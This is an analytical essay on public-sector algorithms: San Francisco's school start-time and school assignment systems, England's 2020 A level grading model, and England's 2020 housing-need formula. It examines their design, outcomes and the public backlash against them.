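Delarue and colleagues describe a survey of about 27,000 parents and staff, and INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) gives nearly 28,000. But Patel, in *Surprise?*, a research poster at Georgia Tech, counted 6,304 responses, 531 of which left the satisfaction question blank. The larger figures are probably the number of people the district invited. If so, just under a quarter responded, which fits Patel's finding that response rates ranged from 10% to almost 50% at most schools and were below 10% at a group of others.

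The survey asked people to rate their satisfaction from 1 (very unsatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied), with 3 as neutral.

| Respondents | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Everyone who answered | 3.26 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 2.90 |
| Black | 2.98 |
| Race not given | 3.11 |
| Filipino | 3.14 |
| White | 3.24 |
| More than one race | 3.25 |
| Asian | 3.41 |
| Pacific Islander | 3.68 |
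| Parents who got their first choice of time | 4.09 |
| Parents who got their second choice | 2.73 |
| Parents who got their third choice | 1.84 |

INFORMS says a majority approved of the changes, but the average rating of 3.26 is only slightly better than neutral. Parents' ratings depended far more on whether they got the time they wanted than on their race. If nearly everyone who rated the schedule also ranked the three times, the averages imply that between 39% and 63% of them got their first choice. Patel also estimated that satisfaction at these schools fell by 0.031 points for each minute a school moved later, or about 1.2 points for a 40-minute move.

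Patel also reweighted the responses to match the district's student population, and the average rose by 0.04 at most. Reweighting cannot show whether satisfied parents were more likely to respond than unhappy ones of the same background. Satisfaction may have affected who responded, since it was slightly lower at schools with higher response rates. Still, the respondents had lived with the schedule for most of a year, while people surveyed in Boston could only say what they thought they would like.

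### Other reasons the schedule may have lasted

The survey is evidence that the schedule was tolerable. Delarue and colleagues also treat it as evidence that their approach works, but the method was not the only thing that had changed since Boston.

The law was one of them. Boston's officials could go back to the old schedule, and they did. San Francisco could not legally keep its old times for older students, so opponents had to argue for a different new schedule rather than for no change. The law may have forced the district to act, but it did not apply to elementary schools, so it does not explain why elementary parents put up with the result.

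The pandemic probably helps explain that. When the district announced the new times in May 2021, its schools had not used their old schedules for over a year. Families had already lost the routines that Boston's parents were defending, and Delarue called the reopening a chance "to start with a clean slate". The district could also argue that a timetable simpler than one with 18 start times would be easier to plan around. Teachers gained weekly planning time, so they had a reason to support the change.

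San Francisco's schedule was also less disruptive than Boston's, possibly because the researchers' spreadsheet let officials quickly see the cost of reducing disruption. But Boston's program could have limited disruption too if the district had set that as a goal, so the important difference may have been the districts' goals rather than their tools.

It is also unclear whether the public ever used the tool. Drossman and colleagues write that Boston's attempt failed because people felt excluded, and that in San Francisco principals, parents and others explored the options themselves. The district describes a narrower process, in which staff gave the algorithm its inputs and district leaders reviewed the scenarios, adjusted them for individual schools and developed a proposal. If that account is complete, San Francisco has shown that officials can make good use of such a tool, but nobody yet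 knows how parents would have used it.

One success isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. A better test would compare San Francisco with California districts that faced the same law and reopening but made their schedules by hand. San Francisco's other algorithm provides a weaker test. Researchers also gave officials an interactive method in that case, but the district had no state deadline to meet.

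### How rankings become school places

San Francisco's neighborhoods have long been segregated, and so are its schools when children attend the nearest one. In 2011 the district adopted an assignment algorithm meant to weaken this link. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi, 2021) describes how it works. Families can rank as many schools as they like, anywhere in the city. Elementary schools give priority to siblings of current students, then to children from the areas with the lowest test scores, and a random draw breaks ties.

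The district uses a variant of the top trading cycles algorithm. In the textbook version, each child points to their favorite school that still has places, and each school points to the child with the highest priority there. The pointers always form at least one closed loop, and each child in a loop gets the school they are pointing to. The program then removes those children and places and repeats the process with everyone else.

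Suppose schools A and B have one place each. Ana has top priority at A but prefers B, and Ben has top priority at B but prefers A. Cal also wants A, where Cal's priority is lower than Ana's but higher than Ben's. Ana points to B, B points to Ben, Ben points to A, and A points to Ana, which completes a loop. Ana and Ben in effect trade places and both get their first choice, while Cal doesn't get a place at A.

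Cal's parents might well complain that Ben got into A with a lower priority than Cal. Another standard algorithm, deferred acceptance, never allows that. But in this example it would send Ana to A and Ben to B, leaving both worse off, and Cal would still have no place. Top trading cycles always produces an assignment in which no child can get a school they prefer without another child getting one they like less.

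Families also have no reason to lie about their preferences. A child rejected by one school competes for the next on the list without losing any priority, so ranking a very popular school first doesn't hurt the child's chances at the others. Economists call such an algorithm strategy-proof. In principle, families don't have to work out a strategy, which matters because some have much more time for that than others.

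### Which assumptions failed

The district's stated goals were to reverse racial isolation, give children equitable access to opportunities and make the process transparent. By 2018 segregation had increased, many schools were more segregated than the neighborhoods around them, and parents were frustrated. That December the board voted to design a new system.

Robertson and colleagues interviewed 13 parents, analyzed 128 Reddit posts and studied the applications of 4,594 incoming kindergartners in 2017. The theory assumed that families already knew which schools they wanted. In practice they had to compare 72 elementary programs, and one parent said the school tours were like a full-time job.

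The theory also assumed that families would understand the procedure and trust it. None of the parents interviewed felt they clearly understood the algorithm. Many people believed it was mostly or entirely random, although chance only breaks ties, and its nickname, "the lottery", probably added to the confusion. Some parents heard they should list as many schools as possible, while others heard that listing only two would improve their chances. Under a strategy-proof algorithm, listing only two doesn't improve a family's chances, and it could leave the child without a place at any school the family chose.

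The algorithm did give disadvantaged children an advantage. About 15% of applicants lived in areas with priority, and 96% of them got their first choice, compared with 58% of other applicants. But the priority children enrolled in schools where on average 45.0% of third graders met the state's English standard, compared with 57.2% for everyone else. Test scores are a crude measure of a school because they partly reflect which children already go there. Even so, the gap suggests that priority did not lead most of these families to the schools the district had in mind.

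Some families could not realistically get to those schools. When a district counselor suggested a school three blocks uphill, one parent without a car replied that there was no way to get a kindergartner with special needs there in the rain. Earlier research suggests that low-income families and families of color are more likely to favor schools that are close to home or whose students share their background, while more privileged parents put more emphasis on test scores. As a result, the applicants to each school were already segregated, and an algorithm that honored their preferences reproduced that segregation in its assignments.

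Priority families also listed fewer schools, an average of 5.5 against 11.6 for other families. Robertson and colleagues think priority families may have had less time to research schools or may have been confident of getting in. The interviews can't show which explanation is right, because most of the parents interviewed were well off. The researchers acknowledge that their data include too few low-income, Black and Hispanic families.

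The algorithm's mathematics was sound, but the system was flawed. It was designed to satisfy families' rankings, which the district used as a proxy for equitable access, and the proxy failed because families didn't choose under equal conditions. The design also didn't account for the hours parents spent on research or the anxiety of not knowing where their child would go. It is harder to say how much of the rise in segregation the algorithm caused, because segregation was rising in schools across the country.

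Not every parent thought the system was unfair. *Algorithmic School Assignment, Neoliberalism, and the Meaning of Fairness*, presented in August 2026, used surveys and interviews in San Francisco and found that the outcomes seemed more legitimate to families partly because they had ranked the schools themselves. The study separates this from the question of whether the assignments were fair, and argues that using an algorithm to assign students hid the unequal resources of the schools families were choosing between.

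### Drawing zones with officials

Irene Lo, a Stanford professor who had studied school assignment in New York, heard about the redesign, attended several board meetings with a colleague and offered to help. Stanford's *Can Redesigning Lottery-Based School Choice Promote Diversity of Enrollment Across a City?* dates the collaboration to 2019. The district wanted diverse schools close to students' homes, and it wanted parents to have a good idea in advance of where their child would go. In December 2020 the board approved a system of zones but did not specify their boundaries. Each zone would contain several schools, and families would rank only the schools in their own zone.

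In *Optimization Meets Participation*, Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo describe a program that draws possible maps by dividing the city into small units and assigning each one to exactly one zone. Every zone must be connected and should have enough places for the children who live there. The zones should also have similar shares of racial minority and low-income students. Because San Francisco has about 6,000 census blocks, the researchers begin with larger units, such as the 59 existing attendance areas, and then refine the boundaries.

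Drawing school zones is harder than drawing electoral districts. Voters are spread fairly evenly, so a program can improve an electoral map by moving one block at a time across a boundary. But moving a block that contains a school shifts hundreds of seats at once and can upset the balance of two zones. Including families' choices in the same calculation also made the problem too large, so the researchers first generated many maps. They then simulated how families would rank the schools in each zone and where deferred acceptance would assign their children, with some seats reserved to increase diversity.

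No map met all of the district's ideal conditions, such as exact racial balance between zones, and officials often could not say in advance how far to relax each one. The researchers therefore drew maps under one set of conditions, got people's reactions, changed the conditions and tried again. As with the start times, this feedback came mainly from district staff, though the district also planned to involve families directly, according to SFUSD's *Student Assignment Policy Research Partnerships*. Under the same plan, Delarue, Lian and Martin would model start times so that each zone offered families a range of hours.

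In the simulations, only the maps with six or seven zones reduced both the number of high-poverty schools and the share of historically underserved students in them. A map with 18 zones did worse on diversity but placed many more children within half a mile of home. A later paper by Lo and colleagues compared zones to citywide choice. Zones with reserved places reduced segregation and kept children close to home, but families had fewer schools to choose from. Citywide choice with reserved places and priority for nearby children could reduce segregation further, but it made it harder to predict where a child would go, so no policy was best on every aim.

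### The return to neighborhood schools

Stanford HAI's *Designing School Choice for Diversity in the San Francisco Unified School District* said the zones would open in the 2024–25 school year, and the researchers later gave the date as 2026–27. The zones did not open in either year. On October 13, 2026, the board voted 5–2 to develop a different system that will guarantee each elementary student a neighborhood school from the fall of 2028. Staff still have to draw the attendance areas.

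The board rejected an alternative that kept more school choice and had more support from parents, Maxwell (2026) reported in *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice*. Before the vote, families asked the district to slow down and warned that neither option addressed the inequities in underserved neighborhoods. Two weeks after the vote, Boehm (2026) found in *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery* that parents disliked the lottery, but many doubted that its replacement would be better.

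Guaranteed neighborhood schools will make assignments very predictable. They will probably do less for integration than large zones would have, since the simulations generally favored larger zones on diversity and the city's neighborhoods are still segregated. Roth (2026), in *School choice in San Francisco*, noted that the paper by Lo and colleagues appeared at almost the same time as the district announced its retreat from choice. The researchers had offered the board a set of tradeoffs, and the board chose one that gave more weight to predictability. In that sense the zones look like a rejected tradeoff, although in this case elected officials rejected them and many parents wanted something else.

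The zones also weaken the case that an interactive method saved the start times. The board approved the zones in the same month the district first contacted Delarue. Both teams let officials adjust the constraints and see the results, but the start times were ready by April 2021 and the zones never had a final map. Only the start-time team had a legal deadline, and it found a schedule that met the district's main goals with acceptable drawbacks. The board had approved the idea of zones before anyone had to say which families would lose access to which schools.

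## England's exam grades, 2020

In August 2020 England used a statistical model to award A level grades, then abandoned those grades four days after issuing them. Most university applicants take A level exams at 18, and universities usually make their offers conditional on the results. The government had cancelled the exams because of the coronavirus pandemic, so the qualifications regulator, Ofqual, had to find another way to grade about 275,000 students.

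### Two requests from ministers

On March 18, 2020, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, announced that the summer exams would not take place. Each student would get the grade they would most likely have achieved in the exams. Five days later, Williamson added that the overall distribution of grades should be similar to that of other years, and he repeated this in a formal direction to Ofqual at the end of the month.

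These requests conflict more than they seem to. Suppose each student in a class of 25 has a 4% chance of failing. On average one will fail, but nobody can say in advance who. Each student will most likely pass, so a forecaster who gives every student their most likely grade will predict no fails. A forecaster who must also match the usual pattern has to pick a student to fail.

Ofqual interviewed more than 50 school staff for its interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Almost all of the teachers interviewed had predicted how students would do on a good day, although they knew that some students have a bad day every year. A level grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail. The teachers' grades would have passed 99.7% of entries, compared with 97.5% in 2019. The share at A or above would have risen from 25.2% to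 37.7%, after changing by one percentage point the year before.

Some of that rise may have been real. But Ofqual worried that generous schools would gain at the expense of strict ones, since it had no time to train teachers to a common standard. It decided from the start to adjust the grades statistically.

### What schools sent in

For each subject, schools submitted the grade that teachers thought most likely for each student, officially called a centre assessment grade, and ranked the students within each grade. Two members of staff signed off each set, the head confirmed it, and nobody was allowed to tell the students. In early June, the exam boards, which normally set and mark the papers, received more than five million grades and rankings for A levels and for GCSEs, which students take at 16.

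Ofqual asked teachers for rankings because people judge better when they compare students with each other than with an abstract standard. In earlier research, about half of teachers' predicted grades were right, a third were too high and a sixth were too low. The correlation between predicted and actual grades was still fairly strong, between 0.76 and 0.85. Ofqual took the correlation as evidence that teachers could rank a class with high accuracy. Yet even a correlation of 0.85 leaves more than a quarter of the variation in grades unexplained, and the model relied on teachers to rank every student exactly right.

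### From a school's record to a student's grade

Ofqual called its method the Direct Centre Performance model, a "centre" being any school or college that enters students for exams. It assumes that a school will do about as well in a subject as it did in recent years, unless this year's students arrived with better or worse results from earlier exams. For each grade, the model calculates the share of a school's students who should get that grade or better:

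P = (1 − r)c + r(c + q − p)

- **P** is the predicted share for this year's students.
- **c** is the share of the school's past students who got that grade or better. For A levels, the past means the previous three years.
- **p** is the share of those past students who would have got it if the school had followed the national pattern, given their GCSE results.
- **q** is the same forecast for this year's students.
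- **r** is the proportion of students whose GCSE results the exam boards could find. They worked it out for the past students and for this year's, and used the lower figure.

The formula simplifies to P = c + r(q − p). If the boards could find no GCSE results, r is zero and P equals c, the school's past results.

To calculate p and q, the exam boards divided students nationally into ten bands by their average GCSE score and counted how many in each band got each A level grade. In Ofqual's illustration, 78.6% of the top band got an A or better, compared with 44.8% of the second band and 3.8% of the sixth. Adding up these chances for all the students at a school gives the number of As to expect from a typical school with the same intake.

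Ofqual's illustrative school had 89 students in the past three years, of whom 17 got an A or better and 4 failed, so c for an A is 17/89, or 19.1%. With slightly rounded figures for the rest, r is 0.9, q is 23% and p is 19%. This year's students have better GCSE results than their predecessors, and the prediction rises to:

P = 19.1% + 0.9 × (23% − 19%) = 22.7%

In a class of 27, that is about six students, so the top six in the teacher's ranking get an A or better. The school's record of fails, 4 in 89, implies about one fail in a class this size. The stronger GCSE results lower the figure a little, but it still rounds to one. The student ranked last therefore gets a U, even if the teacher gave them a C. For a class of 27, the calculation uses neither the teacher's grade nor any work the student did.

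The last step aligned the results with a national forecast for each subject. The model gave every student an invented mark, with 100 marks to a grade and the line for an A at 500. In the class of 27, using Ofqual's figures for the neighboring grades, the sixth student gets about 516 and the seventh about 494. The exam boards pooled these marks from all schools and moved each line until the national share of students above it matched the forecast. If they raised the line for an A to 520, the sixth student would drop to a B because of results at other schools.

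### The exception for small classes

A school that enters three students for Latin has too thin a record to predict from, so Ofqual relied on teachers there. It measured size by combining n, the number of students this year, with m, the number across all the past years:

H = 1 / (0.5/n + 0.5/m)

If H was below 5, students got their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the model alone set the school's grades. In between, the model blended the two, and the weight on the teachers' grades fell steadily from one to zero as H rose. A class of 6 with 18 past students had an H of 9, which put 60% of the weight on the teachers' grades. For an A level class that stayed the same size every year, H was one and a half times the class size, so a class of three or fewer got its teachers' grades and a class of ten or more got the model's.

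Ofqual expected the teachers' grades to be generous, and it considered lowering everyone else's to keep the national totals fixed. It decided against this because students in larger classes would then have paid for the generosity. So national results rose a little, and they rose most in the subjects that schools teach in small groups:

| A level subject | Schools that used teacher grades alone | Share at A or above, compared with the national forecast |
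|---|---|---|
| Latin | 72.4% | +19.7 points |
| German | 69.7% | +15.8 points |
| Music | 68.9% | +17.5 points |
| History | 11.3% | +1.3 points |
| Psychology | 8.3% | +0.5 points |
| Mathematics | 9.1% | +0.4 points |

The rule also favored some kinds of school over others. The next table compares the share of A level entries graded A or better in 2019 with the share under the model.

| Type of school or college | 2019 | Model, 2020 | Change in points |
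|---|---|---|---|
| Private schools | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensives (non-selective state schools) | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academies (state schools outside local council control) | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state schools | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Private schools gained the most, probably because they teach more small classes. Ofqual noted that results by type of school shift every year, and private schools' share had fallen by 1.9 points in 2019. Private schools also started from a much higher base, so their relative gain was close to that of comprehensives. Their number of top grades rose by about 11% from 2019, and comprehensives' by about 10%. The colleges, which often teach large groups, hardly gained by either measure, so their students competed for the same university places with almost no benefit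 from the teachers' generosity.

### How Ofqual chose and tested the model

Ofqual and the exam boards compared 11 approaches. Three, including the one eventually chosen, started from each school's own results. The other eight predicted marks or grades using regression, which estimates how results depend on factors such as students' earlier attainment, and then worked out each school's grade distribution from those predictions. Since nobody had sat the 2020 exams, the researchers tested the approaches by using data from earlier years to predict 2019 grades.

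They also tested a modified version of the chosen model that relied less on a school's record when few students had taken the subject. The share of exactly correct grades was:

| Subject | Chosen model | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| A level biology | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| A level religious studies | 56.7% | 58.4% |
| A level drama | 52.9% | 53.8% |
| A level French | 50.0% | 51.5% |
| GCSE English language | 74.7% | 74.8% |
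| GCSE mathematics | 74.0% | 74.2% |
| GCSE history | 56.3% | 56.7% |
| GCSE music | 39.4% | 40.7% |

The modified version was slightly more accurate in all eight subjects. Ofqual rejected it mainly because its errors depended a little more on a school's mix of students. In GCSE English, for example, both versions underpredicted grades at schools with more girls, and the modified one did so by more. The differences between the versions were tiny. Ofqual also valued a method that four exam boards could run in the same way within weeks and explain to schools.

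Even in the tests, the model gave between a third and a half of the A level students in these subjects the wrong grade. Most errors were small. Excluding schools with fewer than ten entries in a subject, more than 90% of students were within one grade of the correct one in 51 of the 55 A levels tested and 12 of the 22 GCSEs. Ofqual pointed out that exams are imprecise too, and that the model was about as likely to give the correct grade as an ordinary examiner's marking is to produce the same grade as a senior examiner's.

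That comparison favors the model. No teacher rankings existed for 2019, so the researchers ranked students by their actual exam marks and had to predict only how many of each grade a school would get. In 2020 teachers supplied the rankings, and they would sometimes have put students in the wrong order. Ofqual acknowledged that its tests assumed accurate rankings, but its headline accuracy figures depended on that assumption. Other features of the tests made the model look less accurate. For instance, they left out the rule for small classes and used less past data for most GCSEs than the exam boards would have in 2020. Nobody knows the model's true accuracy, but for classes large enough to be graded by formula it was probably lower than the tests suggested.

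The comparison with marking also leaves out two things that mattered to students: an examiner who makes a mistake has at least read the student's paper, and another examiner can read it again.

### Whose grades fell

When students opened their results on August 13, many had lower grades than their teachers had given them. In *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, a later Ofqual study, Noden, Rutherford and colleagues analyzed 457,420 A level entries by 18-year-olds. The model had lowered the grades for 39% of these entries, left 59% unchanged and raised about 2%. In biology it lowered 51%. Across all their subjects, 10.3% of students lost a total of three grades or more.

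Ofqual had stressed on results day that 96.4% of grades were within one grade of the teacher's. That figure included grades that differed from the teacher's by one, which made up more than a third of all entries, and a student can lose a university place over a single grade. The model lowered about 25,000 other entries by two grades or more. It failed 28% of the entries that teachers had graded E, the lowest pass.

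Ofqual had compared the 2020 results with those of 2018 and 2019 by sex, ethnicity, first language, special educational needs and poverty, and found no evidence of bias. The averages mostly support this finding. Among Black students, for example, the share of entries at A or above rose from 16.4% to 17.7%, slightly more than it did among white students.

Results for the poorest students were slightly more mixed. Among students eligible for free school meals, a common marker of poverty in England, the share at A or above stayed at about 18% between 2019 and 2020, while it rose from 24.2% to 25.1% for other students. This made the gap a percentage point wider than in 2019 and slightly wider than in 2018. But the 2020 students on free meals had lower GCSE results than the previous year's group, which could explain the change. At grade C or above, the gap was narrower than in 2018.

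Noden and colleagues then examined which students were most likely to lose three or more grades in total. After accounting for subjects and schools, they found no link with poverty, special needs or the language spoken at home, and the few differences they found were small. At a typical school, the chance of losing that much was 15.7% for a white girl, 14.5% for a white boy, 17% for an Asian girl and 15.6% for an Asian boy. The researchers could not match about one student in six to the national database, and more than 40% of students at private schools and sixth-form colleges lacked background data, so the findings are weaker for those students.

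### Four days in August

England had some warning from Scotland, which ran its own exam system and model. Scotland had published results on August 4 and replaced them with teachers' grades a week later. Just before the English results came out, Williamson promised that students could use a mock exam grade if it was higher. Ofqual published rules for these appeals two days after the results and withdrew them within hours.

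Students protested outside the Department for Education and in Parliament Square. On Monday, August 17, Ofqual told the exam boards to reissue the grades, giving each student the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. As a result, 68% of A level students went up in at least one subject. GCSE results were due that Thursday, so 16-year-olds received the higher grade from the start.

On August 26 Prime Minister Boris Johnson told pupils at a Leicestershire school that their grades had been "almost derailed by a mutant algorithm". Critics soon applied the phrase to the housing-need formula that the government withdrew the same year. The published record shows that the exam model was under its makers' control, contrary to what the phrase suggests. When subjects with many small classes came out above the forecast, Ofqual's interim report described this as the approach "operating as intended".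 The model also did most of what ministers had asked of it on national standards. The share of entries at A or above was 27.6%, about two percentage points higher than in 2019, while teachers had submitted 37.7%.

### Fair on average, unjustified in person

Ofqual defended the grades by showing that gaps between large groups had hardly changed, while students complained that nothing they had done justified their own grades. A model can keep those gaps stable and still give individual students unjustified grades, because errors that fall evenly on rich and poor cancel out in the averages.

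Ofqual's model could deny an A* to a talented student at a school with a poor record. In Ofqual's illustration, 36.1% of students whose GCSE results are in the top national band get an A*. Suppose one such student is in a class of 27 at a school where nobody has earned an A* in the subject for three years. If the other students resemble their predecessors, the school's predicted share of A* grades rises from zero to only about 1.2%, because the model spreads the effect of the student's GCSE results across the whole class. The top student in a class of 27 needs a share of almost 1.9% to get an A*, so this student gets an A at best, unless the final national adjustment lowers the A* boundary.

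Defenders could reply that an A was still the safer prediction for a student with a 36% chance of an A*, who would more often miss it. That defence works for this student, but not for the one at the bottom of the ranking, who got a U although a pass may have been much more likely. The model fitted both students' grades to the school's expected distribution. Doing this for every class allowed it to hold national standards steady and treat schools consistently, which were real benefits. But some students received bad results because someone like them was expected to get them.

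A better model could have predicted schools' results more closely, and better rankings would have reduced the errors within each class. Ofqual oversold the model's accuracy, and to that extent the system was flawed at its stated aim of giving students their most likely grades. But even with perfect forecasts for each school, some students would still have failed exams they never sat. Most of the anger at individual results would have remained, so this was mainly a rejected tradeoff. Ministers had asked for steady national standards, but when they saw the effect on particular teenagers, they decided the standards were not worth it.

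### The review of all four nations

England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland each had their own regulator and method. All four methods used some mix of teachers' grades, rankings and past results, and all four nations went back to the grades that schools had submitted. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which supervises official statistics in the UK, reviewed the four methods together in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021). It aimed to draw lessons rather than judge whether any regulator had done well.

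It concluded that winning public confidence was always going to be extremely difficult. The regulators had a few months, in a lockdown, to do something new that would affect young people's lives on the day of release. The office found that the teams had acted with honesty and integrity, and that their analyses showed no widening of the gaps between groups. It still thought that they could have made better choices in several areas:

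- The regulators had not fully communicated how uncertain the results were, and they published full details of their methods only on results day.
- Too few outside statisticians had examined the methods, and there was limited professional agreement on them.
- The regulators had checked results mostly in bulk. Few people looked at individual grades before release, because the appeals process was supposed to catch errors.
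- When the regulators tested whether the public would accept the approach, they asked mainly about the process and not about its effects on individuals.

Reporters quickly found students whose grades were far below their teachers' predictions, and the office considered such cases predictable. Exam boards held both grades for every student, so they could have listed these cases before results day. Reviewing every entry that had fallen by two grades or more would have meant checking about 25,000 A level results, a large job but probably a feasible one if ministers had allowed time for it. The review would have corrected some of the worst cases, but not the far more common drops of one grade.

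The office believed that a key cause of public anger was the perception that poorer students had lost out, which the regulators' analyses did not support. If so, earlier public discussion of how past results feed into a model could have helped. That is plausible, but evidence about average gaps is unlikely to have reassured a student who was given a U. The office made a similar point when it advised those who commission models to ask whether the results are publicly acceptable even if they are "right", and to be open to approaches that don't use a model.

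It also recommended that central government clearly separate the responsibilities of ministers who commission a model from those of officials who build it, and that public bodies consult the National Statistician about advanced models that matter greatly to the public. The office worried that the episode would frighten public bodies away from useful statistics. It quoted Williamson's promise for the following year: "This year, we will put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms."

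### What the teachers' grades cost

The reversal ended the protests, but it meant giving up the aim of holding standards steady. Stratton, Zanin and Noden (2021), in *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, found that the teachers' grades were on average about half a grade higher than the exam results of the two previous years, at both GCSE and A level. Someone who earned a B in 2019 was competing for jobs and courses with people who might have got an A in 2020 for the same standard of work.

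The researchers found little sign that teachers had favored particular groups. Apart from earlier attainment, all the student and school characteristics they examined explained less than 1% of the variation in A level grades. Students in the most deprived areas did relatively better than before, partly because lower-scoring schools had more room to rise. Girls closed a small gap with boys at A level. Private schools gained slightly more than other schools, and sixth-form colleges gained less, so the replacement grades did not remove the pattern the model's critics had noticed.

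Teachers' generosity also varied by subject and was greatest in those with a lot of coursework, perhaps because teachers based their predictions on coursework marks, which tend to be students' highest. Stratton and colleagues cite earlier Ofqual research in which the order of subjects from hardest to easiest changed much more than in a normal year.

Parents' education may have mattered more than the official data could show. Jake Anders and colleagues at University College London found that A level students with graduate parents gained more from teachers' grades than other students did. This is compatible with Ofqual's finding, because Ofqual's researchers measured disadvantage by free school meals and neighborhood, neither of which shows whether a parent went to university. Graduate parents might have pressed schools harder or chosen more generous ones, or their children might have improved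 more in the months before the exams.

The reversal also treated schools unevenly, which the averages don't show. Some schools had kept their grades close to their past results, and Ofqual had published how many years of data the model would use so that they could. Others had let teachers predict freely. When the model was dropped, students kept the grades their schools had set, whether cautious or optimistic. The model's adjustment would have removed most of that difference.

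Nobody can say which set of grades was more accurate. Noden and colleagues make this point about individual students, who had no summer exam results to compare with their grades. Teachers were probably too generous on average, because the whole country is unlikely to have improved by half a grade in a year when schools closed. But a teacher who had seen two years of a student's work may well have known more about that student than the school's record could show.

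In 2021 the government cancelled exams again, and teachers set the grades without a statistical model. About 44% of A level entries in England got an A or better. At private schools the share was about 70%, compared with 49% under the model withdrawn in 2020. Exams returned in 2022, and Ofqual brought grades back down in two steps, close to the 2019 pattern by 2023, so students in 2022 and 2023 faced tougher grading than those in 2020 and 2021.

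## England's housing-need formula, 2020

In August 2020, the same month it withdrew England's algorithm-adjusted exam grades, the Conservative government proposed a new formula for estimating how many homes each council area needed. Journalists soon called it the "mutant algorithm", a nickname first given to the exam model. Conservative MPs rebelled, and the government dropped the formula in December. Four years later, a Labour government adopted a formula that assigns some rural districts about as much housing need as the abandoned one would have.

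### From a number to a local plan

English councils decide where new homes should go by writing a local plan. Since 2018 they have started from a national formula, the *standard method*, which gives each council a number of homes per year. The House of Commons Library's guide to the method explains that a council can plan for fewer because of constraints on its land. It must still identify sites for at least five years of building. Theresa May, the former prime minister, told MPs that developers can often win on appeal when a council without five years of sites refuses permission. The number therefore matters even though it is formally only a starting point.

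The original method took the projected growth in households, increased it where homes cost more than four times local earnings, and capped the increase at 40%. In August 2020 it produced a figure of about 266,000 homes a year, but the government wanted 300,000. The housing minister, Christopher Pincher, told MPs that existing local plans allowed for only 187,000 (Hansard, 2020).

### Kettering's number

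The proposed formula was:

need = B × [1 + 0.25 × (A − 4)/4 + 0.25 × (A − A₁₀)]

- **B** is the baseline, which is either 0.5% of the area's existing homes or its projected yearly growth in households, whichever is higher.
- **A** is the area's affordability ratio, the median house price divided by median yearly earnings.
- **A₁₀** is the same ratio ten years earlier.

The government also removed the cap.

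Kettering Borough Council's *Proposed new standard method for calculating LHN* applies the proposed formula to Kettering, a town in the English Midlands. The area had 45,340 homes, and 0.5% of that is 227. Official projections had the number of households growing from 44,144 to 49,351 over ten years, or 521 a year, and this higher figure became the baseline. Homes cost 7.42 times earnings in 2019, up from 5.72 in 2009. The 2019 ratio added 21% to the baseline and the ten-year rise added 43%, which gave Kettering 854 homes a year. The old method gave 526, and Kettering had not added more than 801 homes in any year since 2001.

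Each point by which a district's ratio of house prices to earnings exceeded 4 added 6.25% to the baseline, while each point the ratio had risen over the decade added 25%. A district whose ratio had risen from 5 to 7 would get an uplift of 69%, but one whose ratio had stayed at 12 would get 50%. Ministers said they were directing homes to the least affordable places, but the formula gave more weight to recent increases in the ratio than to its current level.

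### Where the numbers rose and fell

Many critics said the formula moved homes from the north to the south. Turley's *Implications of proposed changes to the standard method of assessing housing need* (2020), which the planning consultancy produced with a federation of land promoters and developers, lists every council's number under both methods. Adding them up gives a more complicated picture:

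| Region | Old method | August 2020 proposal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North of England | 43,254 | 49,789 | +15% |
| East of England | 34,900 | 40,453 | +16% |
| South East | 50,080 | 61,274 | +22% |
| London | 71,219 | 93,532 | +31% |
| South West | 27,404 | 36,731 | +34% |
| Midlands | 39,028 | 55,448 | +42% |
| England | 265,885 | 337,227 | +27% |

Every region's total rose, and the Midlands had the largest percentage increase. Nearly a third of southern councils outside London got a lower number than before.

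The clearest reductions were in big cities outside London. Of the 19 large cities there that the government later singled out for extra homes, 11 got lower figures, and the total for all 19 fell by 8%. Manchester's figure fell from 2,613 homes a year to 1,645, while nearby Cheshire East's rose from 1,068 to 1,774. Leicester's fell by 615 homes a year, and neighboring Harborough's rose by 688. In central London, Westminster's figure rose from 1,495 to 5,750.

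### The Conservative revolt

On October 8, 2020, Bob Seely, the Conservative MP for the Isle of Wight, opened a debate on a motion to delay the formula until MPs could vote on it. A Labour MP counted 55 Conservative backbenchers waiting to speak. Seely feared the formula would "hollow out our cities, urbanise our suburbs and suburbanise the countryside", according to the House of Commons debate record, *Planning and House Building* (2020). May objected that the number for Wokingham, which included part of her constituency, would rise from 789 homes a year to 1,635. She thought Wokingham was being punished for having built more than its target in recent years.

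Some of the figures made the formula look more disruptive than it was. Seely said rural and suburban Surrey would have to find 45,000 more homes over 15 years than its local plans allowed for. But Turley's figures for Surrey's 11 councils total 6,810 homes a year under the old method and 6,739 under the new one. Surrey's plans were already far below the old method's total, so its councils would have faced much the same pressure when they next updated their plans, even if the government had changed nothing.

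Northern developers also complained, according to Shoosmiths' *Significant U-turn on the standard method*, that low numbers for their cities contradicted "levelling up", the government's promise to help poorer regions catch up. The Royal Town Planning Institute, the planners' professional body, said the formula would require the north to build 28% fewer homes. It was presumably comparing the numbers with recent building, because the new formula gave the north a higher total than the old one. The old formula had also implied less building than was already happening in many northern areas.

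### Poor inputs and doubtful results

Much of the technical criticism was right. The household projections were the weakest input, and South Worcestershire Councils (2021) opposed using them as a baseline because they are volatile. Lampard and Haynes (2020), in *Keeping up with the numbers*, give the example of Slough, a town west of London. Its baseline fell from 659 homes a year to 279 when the 2018-based projections replaced the 2014-based ones, and its final housing-need figure fell by almost a third even though its affordability uplift rose.

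The projections are also partly circular. Lichfields (2020), a planning consultancy, points out that where builders supply too few homes, fewer people can move in or set up their own households, so the next projection is lower. A shortage can therefore look like a lack of need. The 0.5% floor limited this problem but did not remove it.

The government had known about the problem for some time. Its *Gov response to planning policy guidance* (2019) kept the 2014-based projections even though 55% of responding organizations disagreed. In *Setting the standard*, Lichfields calculated that the newest projections would have cut the old method's national total to about 209,000 homes, fewer than builders were already supplying.

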